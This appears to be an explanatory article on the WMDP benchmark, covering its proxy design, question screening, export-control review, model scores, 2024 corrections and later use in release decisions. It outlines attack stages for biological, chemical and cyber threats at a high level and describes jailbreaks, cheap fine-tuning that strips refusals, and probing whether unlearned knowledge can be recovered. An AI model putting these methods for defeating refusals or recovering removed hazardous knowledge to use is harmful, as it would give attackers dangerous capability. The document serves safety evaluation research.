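# The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark: its design, release and use

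## Why the benchmark tests a proxy for weapons knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public, fixed set of 3,668 questions, each with four answer choices, for comparing how much language models know about subjects closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, built it with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and academics from MIT, Berkeley and more than a dozen other universities. They released a first version with 4,157 questions in March 2024 and replaced it with the current version in April.

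*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024), the paper that accompanied the test, calls the questions a proxy measurement of hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would help someone build or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. The questions deliberately leave out weapons knowledge itself and test a proxy, which is something people measure in place of the real target because they expect the two to rise and fall together.

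### Testing before WMDP

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined "dual-use foundation models". Dual-use means useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The definition covered large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. Examples included making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to acquire, and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Models counted even if they had safeguards. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) explained that this was because a few hundred dollars' worth of further training can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

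The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, naming biosecurity and cybersecurity. It also required developers to report their findings from red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its flaws. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told TIME that various labs had shown their models could be harmful, but that no benchmark existed for comparing how dangerous the models were.

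Before WMDP, evaluations of AI models' weapons knowledge were mostly private and slow. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes six months of work in which leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning the company's model through a special interface, without the monitoring that applies to ordinary users. Anthropic published its general conclusions but withheld the details as highly sensitive. It wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests, but said this would be difficult because the content of the tests would probably be sensitive too.

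OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment, with 100 people. Half had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and half were students. OpenAI randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and its GPT-4 model. Everyone attempted five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Graders did not know who had used the model. With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. It withheld the list of tasks and the grading rubric, so nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment on another model.

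These studies were also narrow. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that OpenAI and a team at the research organisation RAND might have overstated their reassuring results. RAND had examined only whether people could produce a plan for an attack, and OpenAI only whether they could find key information for a defined scenario. Li and colleagues argue more generally that a model can do badly on a test of a few attack routes and still help with the many routes that nobody tested, and that outside researchers can do little to fill this gap while the tests stay private.

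OpenAI defended its slow method by arguing that only trials with people can show how far a model improves access to information. A person rewords questions, catches the model's errors and follows up, and a fixed list of questions and answers misses all of that. WMDP lacks this realism, but it covers far more material, and anyone with access to a model can run it.

WMDP's second intended use is to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has a chosen body of knowledge. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but attackers get around it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the release, says that refusal training teaches a model to suppress what it knows, whereas unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, leaving a jailbreak nothing to extract.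 Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy, and most earlier benchmarks tested whether a model could forget particular records or an artificially chosen set of facts. Researchers who instead want to remove dangerous knowledge of virology have to check after every attempt whether that knowledge is gone and whether the model still knows ordinary biology. They can't convene a panel of biosecurity experts each time, so they need a test like WMDP.

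### The disclosure problem

A benchmark that anyone can run needs a public answer key. If its questions covered the decisive steps in making a weapon, anyone who downloaded the file would get those steps, already checked by experts. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information, and OpenAI had given the same reason for withholding its tasks. The choice of topics can also be revealing, even when the answers are harmless. Anjali Gopal, a SecureBio researcher and co-author of the paper, told TIME that a careless biosecurity test could end up telling people "exactly where you go to find the biggest type of threat."

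Collecting the dangerous facts would be risky even if nobody meant to publish them. The Center for AI Safety's March 2024 newsletter, *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, points out that someone could leak or steal the collection. The unlearning method released with WMDP therefore works on whole topics of dual-use concern, without requiring a list of the secrets to remove.

The other option is to keep the test secret, which the US government has since chosen for cyber capabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Donald Trump rescinded the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, and an order he signed in June 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process. A classified test can ask directly about dangerous knowledge, but a university group that wants to compare open models or try out an unlearning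 method can't use it. WMDP was kept public, and its questions test a proxy for that knowledge instead.

### Questions next to the hazard

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three hazard levels, which they mark by colour.

| Level | Example in biology | Example in computer security | Role in WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Basic facts, such as what mitochondria do | Basic facts, such as that ransomware is malicious software | Unlearning should preserve it |
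| Yellow | Expert-level virology | Groundwork for research on software vulnerabilities | The questions test it |
| Red | Biological weapons | Attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | The real target, kept out of the questions |

Evaluators use a model's yellow (proxy) knowledge to infer its red (hazardous) knowledge, and developers who unlearn the yellow material expect the model to lose much of the red as well. Both uses require each question to have a definite relation to the hazard. The WMDP paper describes three such relations, each with an example from a different field.

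A *precursor* is knowledge a person needs at an earlier stage. In the paper's biology example, research into making existing pathogens more dangerous precedes the development of new viruses. The WMDP paper predicts that a model that has lost the earlier knowledge will also have lost much of the later knowledge.

A *neighbour* belongs to the same topic as the hazard but is less sensitive. In chemistry, a topic such as synthesis or the procurement of materials includes questions ranging from harmless to very dangerous. WMDP uses questions close to the boundary of what is dangerous to approximate the ones beyond it.

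A *component* is one part of a dangerous whole. A cyberweapon needs a payload that does the damage, a trigger that sets it off and a means of infecting its target. A question can cover one of these parts without explaining how to combine them. Since defenders need to understand some of the same parts, WMDP's questions cover components used mainly for offense.

Some of these relations are stronger evidence than others. If a precursor or a component is indispensable, a model that does not know it cannot supply the complete recipe, so the inference from yellow to red is close to a logical one. For neighbours the inference is statistical. Texts that cover the milder questions in a topic tend to cover the worse ones too, so a model that has learned the first has probably learned some of the second. Unusual training data could break that link, as could an unlearning method that erased only the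 milder material. Li and colleagues claim only that their questions "approximate or correlate with" the hazard. They tested the link on 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish.

Li and colleagues concede that WMDP, though a proxy, "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use." It gathers thousands of facts closely related to weapons work, and information that poses no security risk in isolation may pose one in combination, a concern the 2023 order raised about government data. To guard against this, Li and colleagues had experts review the benchmark and had it legally checked against export controls, the US rules that restrict the release of certain technical information to foreign persons.

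The idea of using a proxy predates the benchmark. In a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, the applicants asked for $280,000 to pay the consultants and contractors who would build the dataset. They got $190,000, all that remained in the fund. The proposal is undated, but Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, cited "the recent EO" (executive order) in supporting it, which places it between the end of October 2023 and the benchmark's release in March 2024. The applicants promised datasets of precursor knowledge that would not itself be an information hazard, then methods for unlearning that knowledge, and finally a report to NIST to inform its standards. They also planned to cover radiological and nuclear knowledge, which the finished benchmark leaves out.

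The proposal warns that the dataset would be useless for unlearning if the hired experts wrote questions on general biology and chemistry instead of precursors. In the paper's later terms, the questions would be green instead of yellow. A high score would then reflect general scientific knowledge, and removing that knowledge would damage the model without making anyone safer.

### What a score can show

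WMDP uses four-choice questions because a computer can mark them and researchers already use the format widely to test what models know. The testing program shows the model a question with its four options and records which letter, A to D, the model rates as most probable. Blind guessing would produce a score of 25%, so a score near that level is no evidence that the model knows the material.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. Wang went further, telling TIME that a sufficiently low score makes it "very likely" that a system is safe. A model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to reason from separate facts to the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Li and colleagues suggest that a score above some threshold could flag a model for closer examination, for instance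 by biosecurity experts.

A low score is reassuring only if performance on the yellow questions tracks red knowledge, including knowledge in areas the questions don't cover. Li and colleagues left out some areas of dual-use biology because they could not safely list them in public, and they acknowledge that a fixed set of questions cannot anticipate new threats. The score must also reflect what the model contains. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubted this for models that had undergone unlearning. She told TIME that it is easy to test whether a model can answer questions, but that such a test may not reveal whether the information is gone.

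A low score indicates safety only if the missing knowledge also stays out of the model. Li and colleagues accept that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, malicious users can trivially train the missing material back in. Retraining is not always necessary. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that a model trained on data filtered to remove hazardous material could still use such material when someone supplied it in the prompt. A low score is therefore most informative about a model that its developer keeps on its own servers and that has no access to dangerous documents. For other models, Wang's claim that a low score means "very likely" safe is too strong.

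The caution about high scores needs less support, because it holds as long as doing harm takes more than knowing the answers. There was evidence for that when WMDP appeared. GPT-4 got 82% of the biology questions right, yet in OpenAI's experiment the advantage it gave people was too small to distinguish from chance. The multiple-choice format partly explains this gap. WMDP drew many of its biology questions from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training, and a model that has memorised a sentence can do as well on such a question as one that understands the subject. The questions also don't test whether a model would give a user timely help during an actual attempt. Anthropic reported a similar gap in March 2025. Its newest model at the time gave novices some help in planning tasks related to biological weapons, but even their best plan contained mistakes that would have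 made it fail.

Some critics argue that knowledge is the wrong thing to measure, because the real difficulty in making a biological weapon is getting the materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that automated laboratories and outsourced experiments may remove that difficulty, and that certain kinds of knowledge help a person get around it. They add that knowing about a deadlier agent raises the expected damage even if every other obstacle remains. These are good reasons to measure knowledge, but a model's score still does not measure how dangerous it is.

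A high WMDP score does not necessarily mean that a model can connect the facts it knows, but this caution is less reassuring for models that reason well. In early 2024, it was reasonable to suppose that a model might know the facts but be unable to connect them. That becomes less plausible as models get better at long chains of reasoning. WMDP cannot measure this improvement because its questions test knowledge of individual facts, not the ability to combine them.

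## How experts wrote and screened the questions

Each WMDP question started from a threat model, which describes the steps an attacker would take and where a language model could help. According to TIME, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked specialists in biosecurity, chemical weapons and cybersecurity to list the ways harm could arise in their fields. The specialists then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know to cause each harm.

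### The three threat models

In biology, the attacker first plans an attack, a stage called ideation, and then enters a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. Designing means finding the blueprint for a hazardous agent, building means making it, testing means measuring its properties, and learning means using the results to revise the design. Eventually the attacker releases the agent. Li and colleagues concentrate on transmissible agents that could cause a pandemic, such as influenza and smallpox, because they expect advances in synthetic biology to make these easier to obtain or modify. They also include some questions on lethal agents that do not spread this way, such as anthrax.

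The questions cover the biology chain unevenly. Those on ideation cover past bioweapons and bioterrorism, published research on making pathogens more dangerous, and viral vectors, which are viruses engineered to carry genes into cells. Those on building cover reverse genetics (the reconstruction of viruses in the laboratory) and knowledge that widens access to pathogens. Questions about laboratory assays cover testing and learning. Li and colleagues name no group of questions for the design stage. They also deliberately added nothing about the release of potential pandemic pathogens, so release comes up mainly in the historical questions. A biology score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could help with design or release.

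Some of these choices are debatable, such as including viral vectors, which gene therapy depends on. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits, but they included the topic because they believe that wide public access to this knowledge has little value and could do harm. A medical researcher who relies on a language model might disagree.

The cybersecurity model has four stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about a target. In weaponisation and vulnerability discovery, the attacker looks for flaws in the target's software and writes exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. In exploitation, the attacker launches the exploits to deliver something harmful. In post-exploitation, the attacker keeps control of the compromised machine undetected.

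Li and colleagues focused most on finding flaws and writing exploits. This is often the hardest part of an attack and can take years against a valuable target, but far less skilled attackers can use an exploit once someone has packaged it in a ready-made tool. Li and colleagues also expected language models to be especially useful for this work, because models that can use tools and read long inputs are good at handling large amounts of unstructured data.

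The chemistry model covers explosives as well as chemical weapons. It follows an attack from procuring materials to synthesis, purification, covert transport and deployment. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker must avoid the attention of police and regulators at every step, and so has to work mostly outside regulated laboratories and without the large chemical suppliers.

In all three fields, Li and colleagues mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because developers who used WMDP to guide unlearning might otherwise remove it from their models. They think offensive and defensive knowledge are easiest to separate in biology, where a model could lose its knowledge of historical weapons programmes and still help to develop countermeasures. Most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. TIME reported that the researchers did not try to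 remove dangerous chemistry knowledge because they judged it too intertwined with general knowledge. They use the chemistry questions only to measure what models know.

### What the 3,668 questions cover

| Part | Questions in the current version | Share | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 35% | Past bioweapons, reverse genetics, enhanced pathogens, viral vectors, access to pathogens |
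| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 54% | Reconnaissance, vulnerability discovery, exploitation, post-exploitation |
| Chemistry | 408 | 11% | General knowledge of the materials, synthesis, procurement, purification, deployment |

Cybersecurity has more questions than biology and chemistry combined, so an average over the whole benchmark would mostly reflect cybersecurity. It makes sense to read the three scores separately, as Li and colleagues report them. Within biology, past bioweapons and reverse genetics account for 449 questions, just over a third.

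Many of the cybersecurity questions ask a model to read code or data and work out what it does. In the current version, 283 questions concern assembly code, a readable form of the basic instructions a processor carries out. Others concern network packets, the small units in which data travels between computers, or functions in a program's source code. In the first release, 300 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions were about packets and 380 were about functions. Together with the assembly questions, these made up well over a third of the total.

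This makes a cybersecurity score harder to interpret than a biology score. A model can get better at reading code by training on ordinary programs, without learning anything from texts about hacking, so a rising score may reflect general skill more than hazardous knowledge. That skill still matters for safety because attackers need it too, but a developer could hardly remove it without making the model worse at programming.

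In the first release, 130 of the 412 chemistry questions covered general knowledge of the dangerous materials and their properties, the largest category. Another 78 covered synthesis, 65 deployment and 41 procurement. The remaining 98 covered purification, analysis of the product, avoiding detection and miscellaneous subjects.

Every question has the same format. The following example is invented, and it uses school biology, which is much easier than anything in the benchmark:

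> Which part of a plant cell carries out photosynthesis?
>
> A. The nucleus
> B. The chloroplast
> C. The vacuole
> D. The cell wall

The correct answer is B. When researchers run the test, their program adds a line at the top that names the subject and puts the word "Answer:" at the end, to prompt the model for a letter.

### Authors, checkers and cost

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. The team later collected the papers behind the biology questions as training material for unlearning.

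At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality, which made shared blind spots less likely. Li and colleagues do not report how often the checkers disagreed. The April 2024 version had 489 fewer questions than the March version. Developers still rely on this checking. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which assesses a language model on all 408 chemistry questions, cites it when describing the test.

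The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. TIME reported that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI paid the experts $200,000, or about $48 for each of the 4,157 questions in the first release. According to SecureBio's Anjali Gopal, much of the work went into finding ways to test for dangerous knowledge with questions that were safe to publish.

### The hazard review

The review began with domain experts, who flagged any question they thought contained sensitive information. Each expert relied on their own model of the risks rather than a shared standard. The team immediately dropped every question that an expert flagged.

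Most of the experts' concerns were about biology and chemistry, so Li and colleagues added "cross-checking" in those two fields. Two additional experts decided whether each question was sensitive. The paper does not explain what happened when the two disagreed. Cybersecurity questions did not get this review, so experts screened more than half of the benchmark for hazards only once, during the initial flagging.

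During this process the team removed 122 biology questions, which it kept as a private set for testing the proxy. The first release contained 1,520 biology questions, so the team withheld about one for every twelve it published. The writers were already trying to stick to questions that were safe to publish, in what the paper marks as yellow knowledge, but they still fairly often wrote ones that were not. This is a good reason to have other people review the questions, and it makes it plausible that some of the published ones are borderline. Li and colleagues give no comparable figures for chemistry or cybersecurity.

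### The export-control check

Because anyone in the world can download the dataset, the team checked it against two sets of export controls. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and related technical data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover many other goods, software and technology.

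ITAR matters for WMDP because its list of military items includes chemical and biological agents, in a category that the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) revised. The *Technical data* section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines technical data as information required for purposes such as designing, producing or using a listed item. The definition excludes information in the public domain and scientific principles that schools and universities commonly teach. The eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* part generally requires a US person to get a licence before disclosing any other technical data to a foreign person, whether in conversation, on paper or electronically.

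The two sets of rules differ in how information becomes public. Under the EAR, publishing information is usually enough to exempt it. The eCFR's *Published* section exempts unclassified technology once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, expressly including by posting it on a public website. It also exempts computer-readable datasets that researchers submit to journals or open conferences intending to publish them. The exceptions cover certain encryption software and files for manufacturing firearms, which have little in common with multiple-choice questions.

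ITAR is stricter. Its definition of the public domain, reproduced on Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available* page, lists specific routes such as bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. General public release also counts, but only with approval from the responsible government agency, according to NASA's *ITAR Definitions* page. The definition also covers fundamental research at US universities if researchers ordinarily publish the results. According to the Export Law Blog, the State Department's licensing office once argued that pictures on the internet were not in the public domain because the definition did not mention the internet. On that reading, the WMDP team could not have exempted controlled technical data from ITAR just by posting it online.

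Li and colleagues could have satisfied ITAR in several ways. Questions based on open-access papers repeat information that was already public, some others may cover commonly taught science, and the exemption for university research may apply to part of the work. They do not say in the paper which of these grounds they relied on, whether the lawyers had any questions removed, or whether a government agency gave approval. They write in the abstract that they filtered out export-controlled information, but they describe the legal check only as assessing publication for compliance "with the support and guidance of external counsel". They are only slightly more definite in the release announcement, where they write that they "closely adhered" to the export control laws.

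Legal compliance is weak evidence of safety. The EAR exempts published information because it is public, even if it is useful to an attacker. The experts' review is much better evidence of safety.

### Objections to the test

Li and colleagues respond to the concern that WMDP could help attackers by pointing to the screening process. Their choice of topics also helps reduce this risk, since they consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas to include. They say the questions on building an agent mostly cover knowledge "that a low-skilled actor can readily obtain through routine online sources". An attacker would gain little from finding such knowledge in a benchmark.

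That is a better answer for single facts than for the whole collection. The reviewers judged questions one at a time, but an attacker could get a roadmap by seeing which topics specialists considered important and how they fit together. However, Li and colleagues based their biology and cybersecurity threat models on earlier public work, so an attacker could already have found the general stages elsewhere. The gaps left at the design and release stages also make the biology questions a poor guide to a complete attack.

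However, if anyone can look up the answer to a question, answering it correctly does not show that a model could give an attacker new information. Relying on easily available knowledge therefore makes the benchmark more dependent on the assumed link between the proxy and the real hazard.

Li and colleagues respond to the objection that knowledge is not the real bottleneck mainly by discussing materials and equipment, but the objection also applies to laboratory skill. On skill, they note that the biology questions include some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up through experience, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment. This only partly answers the objection, because a multiple-choice question can show that a model recognises the cause of a problem among four options, but not whether it would find the cause from a novice's incomplete description or whether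 the novice could then carry out the repair.

Li and colleagues largely accept that the practical obstacles in chemistry are serious. They say that materials are harder to buy without access to the large suppliers, and that delicate syntheses and purifications are much harder outside a well-equipped laboratory. They therefore wrote questions about those obstacles. Procurement, synthesis and purification accounted for 139 of the 412 chemistry questions in the first release.

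A single chemistry score can still obscure how well a model answers questions about the obstacles. On the first release, a model that got all 41 procurement questions wrong and every other chemistry question right would have scored 90%. If procurement is the main obstacle, evaluators need to score those questions separately.

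## The 2024 release, the first scores and the corrections

Li and colleagues published their paper on March 5, 2024, along with the questions, code, models and collections of text for unlearning research. The questions had the fewest restrictions. Anyone could read them on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets, or download them in a compressed file. The file had a password, but they printed it next to the download link, so it could at most hinder programs that gather text automatically. They released the code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse.

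A developer who wants a model to unlearn a topic needs texts about that topic. For biology, Li and colleagues collected scientific papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, including the papers behind the benchmark's own questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and kept the passages that a language model rated 9 or higher, on a scale of 0 to 10, for detailed content about cyberattacks. Researchers who preferred to practise unlearning on harmless subjects could use collections on economics, law and physics from openly licensed textbooks.

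Researchers had to apply to SecureBio for the biology papers through an online form that asked for their name and institutions and the names of everyone else who might see the collection. They also had to agree not to pass it on without permission. Although the papers were already in print and the questions were new, the collection identifies the biomedical papers that specialists think are relevant to misuse, and a paper contains far more information than a four-choice question.

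The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later put the biology collection on Hugging Face, and its download instructions no longer mention the form. CAIS's project page there, *WMDP Benchmark*, also offers copies of Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral that the team had trained to try to remove hazardous knowledge. Because the original models were already free to download, publishing these copies gave attackers nothing new, and it let other researchers try to recover the knowledge.

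### Reactions in the press

TIME reported on the benchmark the day it was released. The article quoted four people, three of them co-authors. The fourth, Miranda Bogen, doubted that a low score after unlearning shows that the information is gone. Hendrycks replied that the team had checked this in several ways.

One check used a linear probe, a simple statistical tool for reading the right answer from a model's internal activity even when the model does not give it. Li and colleagues trained the probe on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half, where it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated jailbreak against Yi-34B. It succeeded against the original model within 50 steps, but the altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500. These results answer Bogen only weakly, because the jailbreak experiment used one biology prompt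 and one cybersecurity prompt, and a simple probe can miss knowledge that a model stores in a more complicated form.

Hendrycks and Bogen agreed that safety needs several layers of protection. Wang told TIME that he hoped all developers of open models would adopt WMDP as one of their main benchmarks, which would push them to "minimize the safety issues". Published scores can help hold these developers accountable, but unlearning is much less useful for open models because further training can restore the removed knowledge, as the Center for AI Safety acknowledged in its newsletter that month.

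### What the first models scored

On the current version, GPT-4 answered 82.2% of the biology questions, 55.3% of the cybersecurity questions and 64.7% of the chemistry questions correctly. Li and colleagues included GPT-4 to show the best performance expected at the time. They also tested smaller open models, including Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, which have about 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The table gives these two models' scores on the first release and GPT-4's scores on both versions.

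| Model | Version of the benchmark | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | First release | 65.5% | 42.9% | 44.2% |
| Yi-34B | First release | 76.3% | 45.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4 | First release | 81.6% | 51.8% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4 | Current version | 82.2% | 55.3% | 64.7% |

These percentages overstate what the models know, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its score will be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (score − 25)/75 when the score is in percentage points. For GPT-4 in biology, that is (82.2 − 25)/75, or about 76%. The same correction gives 53% in chemistry and 40% in cybersecurity, where GPT-4's raw score was above 50%.

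The correction is rough because models seldom guess blindly. A model that can rule out two of the four options will be right half the time on questions it can't fully answer, and the formula counts some of that partial knowledge as full knowledge. The correction is still useful for low scores, such as Zephyr-7B's 42.9% in cybersecurity, which it reduces to about 24%.

Yi-34B's scores were arguably more worrying than GPT-4's. Yi-34B came within six points of GPT-4 in all three fields, and anyone could download it and train away its refusals, whereas OpenAI could monitor how people used GPT-4 and change the model if something went wrong.

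The three models ranked in the same order in every field and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, where they scored 58.5%, 72.9% and 83.4%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the matching order is what one would expect if WMDP scores largely reflected general capability. This makes it hard to tell from these scores alone whether one model has an unusual amount of hazardous knowledge for its ability.

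### The test on the private set

Li and colleagues tested the proxy directly on the private set, the 122 biology questions that their reviewers had held back. They gave models these questions in the same format as the public ones, before and after unlearning. The first version of the paper covers Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and the later version covers only Zephyr-7B. In every case, accuracy on the private set was similar to accuracy on the public biology questions. The paper shows the private results only in a chart, without exact numbers.

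The later version uses an unlearning method called RMU, which trains a model further so that texts on hazardous topics disrupt its internal activity but ordinary texts do not. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the public biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above chance.

For this model and this unlearning method, accuracy on the private set fell too, which is the paper's best evidence for the proxy. If the method had erased only the milder material that the public questions cover, the public score would have dropped while the private score stayed near 64%, and a developer relying on WMDP would have wrongly thought the model safe.

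The test is much less informative about smaller differences. With *n* questions and an accuracy of *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an accuracy of 64% on 122 questions, that is about 8.5 points either way, so a model that scored 64% on the private set might have a true accuracy on such questions anywhere from about 55% to 73%. The fall after unlearning was far too large to be sampling error, but a model could know appreciably more of the sensitive material than its public score suggests, and the difference might not show up on 122 questions.

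The close match after unlearning is also weaker evidence than the match before it. A model that can no longer answer questions on a subject will score about 25% on any four-choice test of it, whether or not the questions are dangerous. Unlearning seems to have had roughly that effect on virology. In the first version of the paper, Zephyr-7B's score on the virology section of MMLU, which covers introductory material, falls from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance. The private score may therefore have fallen because the model lost virology in general. A developer worried about misuse might accept that loss, but the drop in the private score would then be little evidence that the public questions measure hazardous knowledge any better than ordinary virology questions would.

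A stronger test would compare public and private scores across a dozen or more unaltered models of different ability, but outsiders cannot run it without the private set. Li and colleagues did not report a comparable test for cybersecurity or chemistry. The private questions also began as candidates for the public set, so they resemble it in origin and format. Agreement between the two sets does not show that a score predicts what a model could do for someone attempting an attack. Li and colleagues measured the ability to answer more sensitive questions, so their claim that models with lower scores "are less capable for malicious use" goes beyond their results.

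### The corrections of March and April 2024

Three days after the release, Li and colleagues replaced the cybersecurity questions because Timothée Chauvin had pointed out a fault in how they had randomised the answer choices. Answer order matters because, if B were the right answer to 40% of the questions, a model that always chose B would score 40% without knowing anything, and 25% would no longer be the right baseline for every model.

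They made much larger changes on April 23. They fixed formatting and character-encoding errors. They removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long, because testing programs usually process questions in fixed-size batches and a few very long ones make this difficult. They also removed biology questions with too little dual-use potential, after comments from staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

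| Part | First release | Current version | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | 247 | 16% |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 | 11% |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | 4 | 1% |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | 489 | 12% |

The only reason Li and colleagues give for removing biology questions is that they were too mild, a problem the funding proposal on Manifund had warned about. The quality checks and the hazard review had not reliably caught such questions, and readers at other companies were the ones who noticed them. This is a good argument for publishing a benchmark, since a private one could have kept those questions for years.

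In cybersecurity, the number of questions on assembly code fell from 410 to 283, accounting for more than half of the questions removed in that field. Long code listings are an obvious source of overlong questions. The cut was made for convenience, but as a result the current version's score gives slightly less weight to reading low-level code.

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. GPT-4's chemistry score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, although Li and colleagues removed only four chemistry questions. GPT-4 answered 246 of the 412 questions in the first release correctly. Even if it had got all four removed questions wrong, its score on the remaining 408 would have risen only to 60.3%, so most of the five-point rise must have another cause. The repairs to formatting and characters are the most likely explanation, though a change in the testing software or in GPT-4 itself could have contributed.

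No fixed adjustment converts one version's scores into the other's, because some models' scores rose and others fell. In biology, GPT-4's score rose by 0.6 points and Zephyr-7B's fell by 1.8, which widened the gap between them from 16.1 points to 18.5 with no evidence that either model's knowledge had changed.

The published scores for the unlearning methods CUT and RMU also can't be compared directly, because they come from different sets of questions. CUT, the method in the first version of the paper, lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 29.3%, and RMU lowered it to 31.2%. Li and colleagues describe RMU as a simpler method with similar performance.

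Rounding can obscure which version a score comes from. TIME gave GPT-4's biology score as 82%, which is correct for both versions, but its figures for Yi-34B apply only to the first release. In older results, 4,157 questions or the unlearning method CUT indicates the first release, while 3,668 questions or RMU indicates the current version. According to CAIS, Hugging Face shows no update to the questions since April 27, 2024, so later results should normally refer to the same set.

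### The paper's later versions

Li and colleagues published the corrected paper in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major peer-reviewed conference. That version describes 3,668 questions and RMU. Its abstract drops the earlier statement that the team had filtered out sensitive and export-controlled information. The longer abstract on Scale AI's website, which also gives the current figures, keeps the statement but mentions only sensitive information. Li and colleagues do not explain the change in wording.

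In July 2025 or later, the team posted a further revision to arXiv, the public server where the paper first appeared, updating some of its policy references. In the passage where Li and colleagues hope that WMDP will inform NIST's guidance on AI risk, they now cite President Trump's January 2025 order on AI and *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. An earlier version cited President Biden's 2023 order there. The abstract and introduction still open with the Biden order, which Trump had already rescinded.

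The revision also brought back old results. The abstract on the server's listing page mentions 3,668 questions and RMU, but the document itself describes 4,157 questions and CUT, and puts GPT-4 at 81.6% in biology. Perhaps someone updated the references in an old file by mistake. The scores in the newest document are for a set of questions that the team withdrew in April 2024. The scores in the seventh version of the paper match the questions now available for download.

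## How the scores have been used and tested since 2024

### Scores in release decisions

Developers who publish the weights of their models have used WMDP as one of several checks before release. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code, with three open models that were already available to download. All four answered WMDP's cybersecurity questions and attempted practical hacking exercises, including 40 competition challenges from the Cybench collection and 10 practice computers from the training site Hack The Box.

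| Model | WMDP cybersecurity score | Cybench challenges solved, out of 40 | Average share of steps completed on Hack The Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% |

Meta concluded that CWM was no more dangerous than what was already available, rated its risk "moderate" and published the weights. WMDP was a small part of the evidence, which also included private tests of biological knowledge.

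The table gives mixed evidence on whether WMDP scores predict practical ability. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest WMDP score but solved the fewest Cybench challenges, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest WMDP score and solved the most. On Hack The Box, the two models with the higher WMDP scores got further. Meta gave the models more help there, telling them what kinds of flaws to look for and supplying the result of any step they failed. Knowledge may matter more when a model is given a plan. This is weak evidence, because the table covers only four models and the best and worst were only four challenges apart on Cybench.

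Reflection, another developer of open models, used WMDP's chemistry questions to help assess its Beam model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates Beam's chemical risk as "Limited", the same rating it gives for biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. Under Reflection's definition, a model with this rating does not materially help attackers over defenders or add to the threats that comparable open models already pose.

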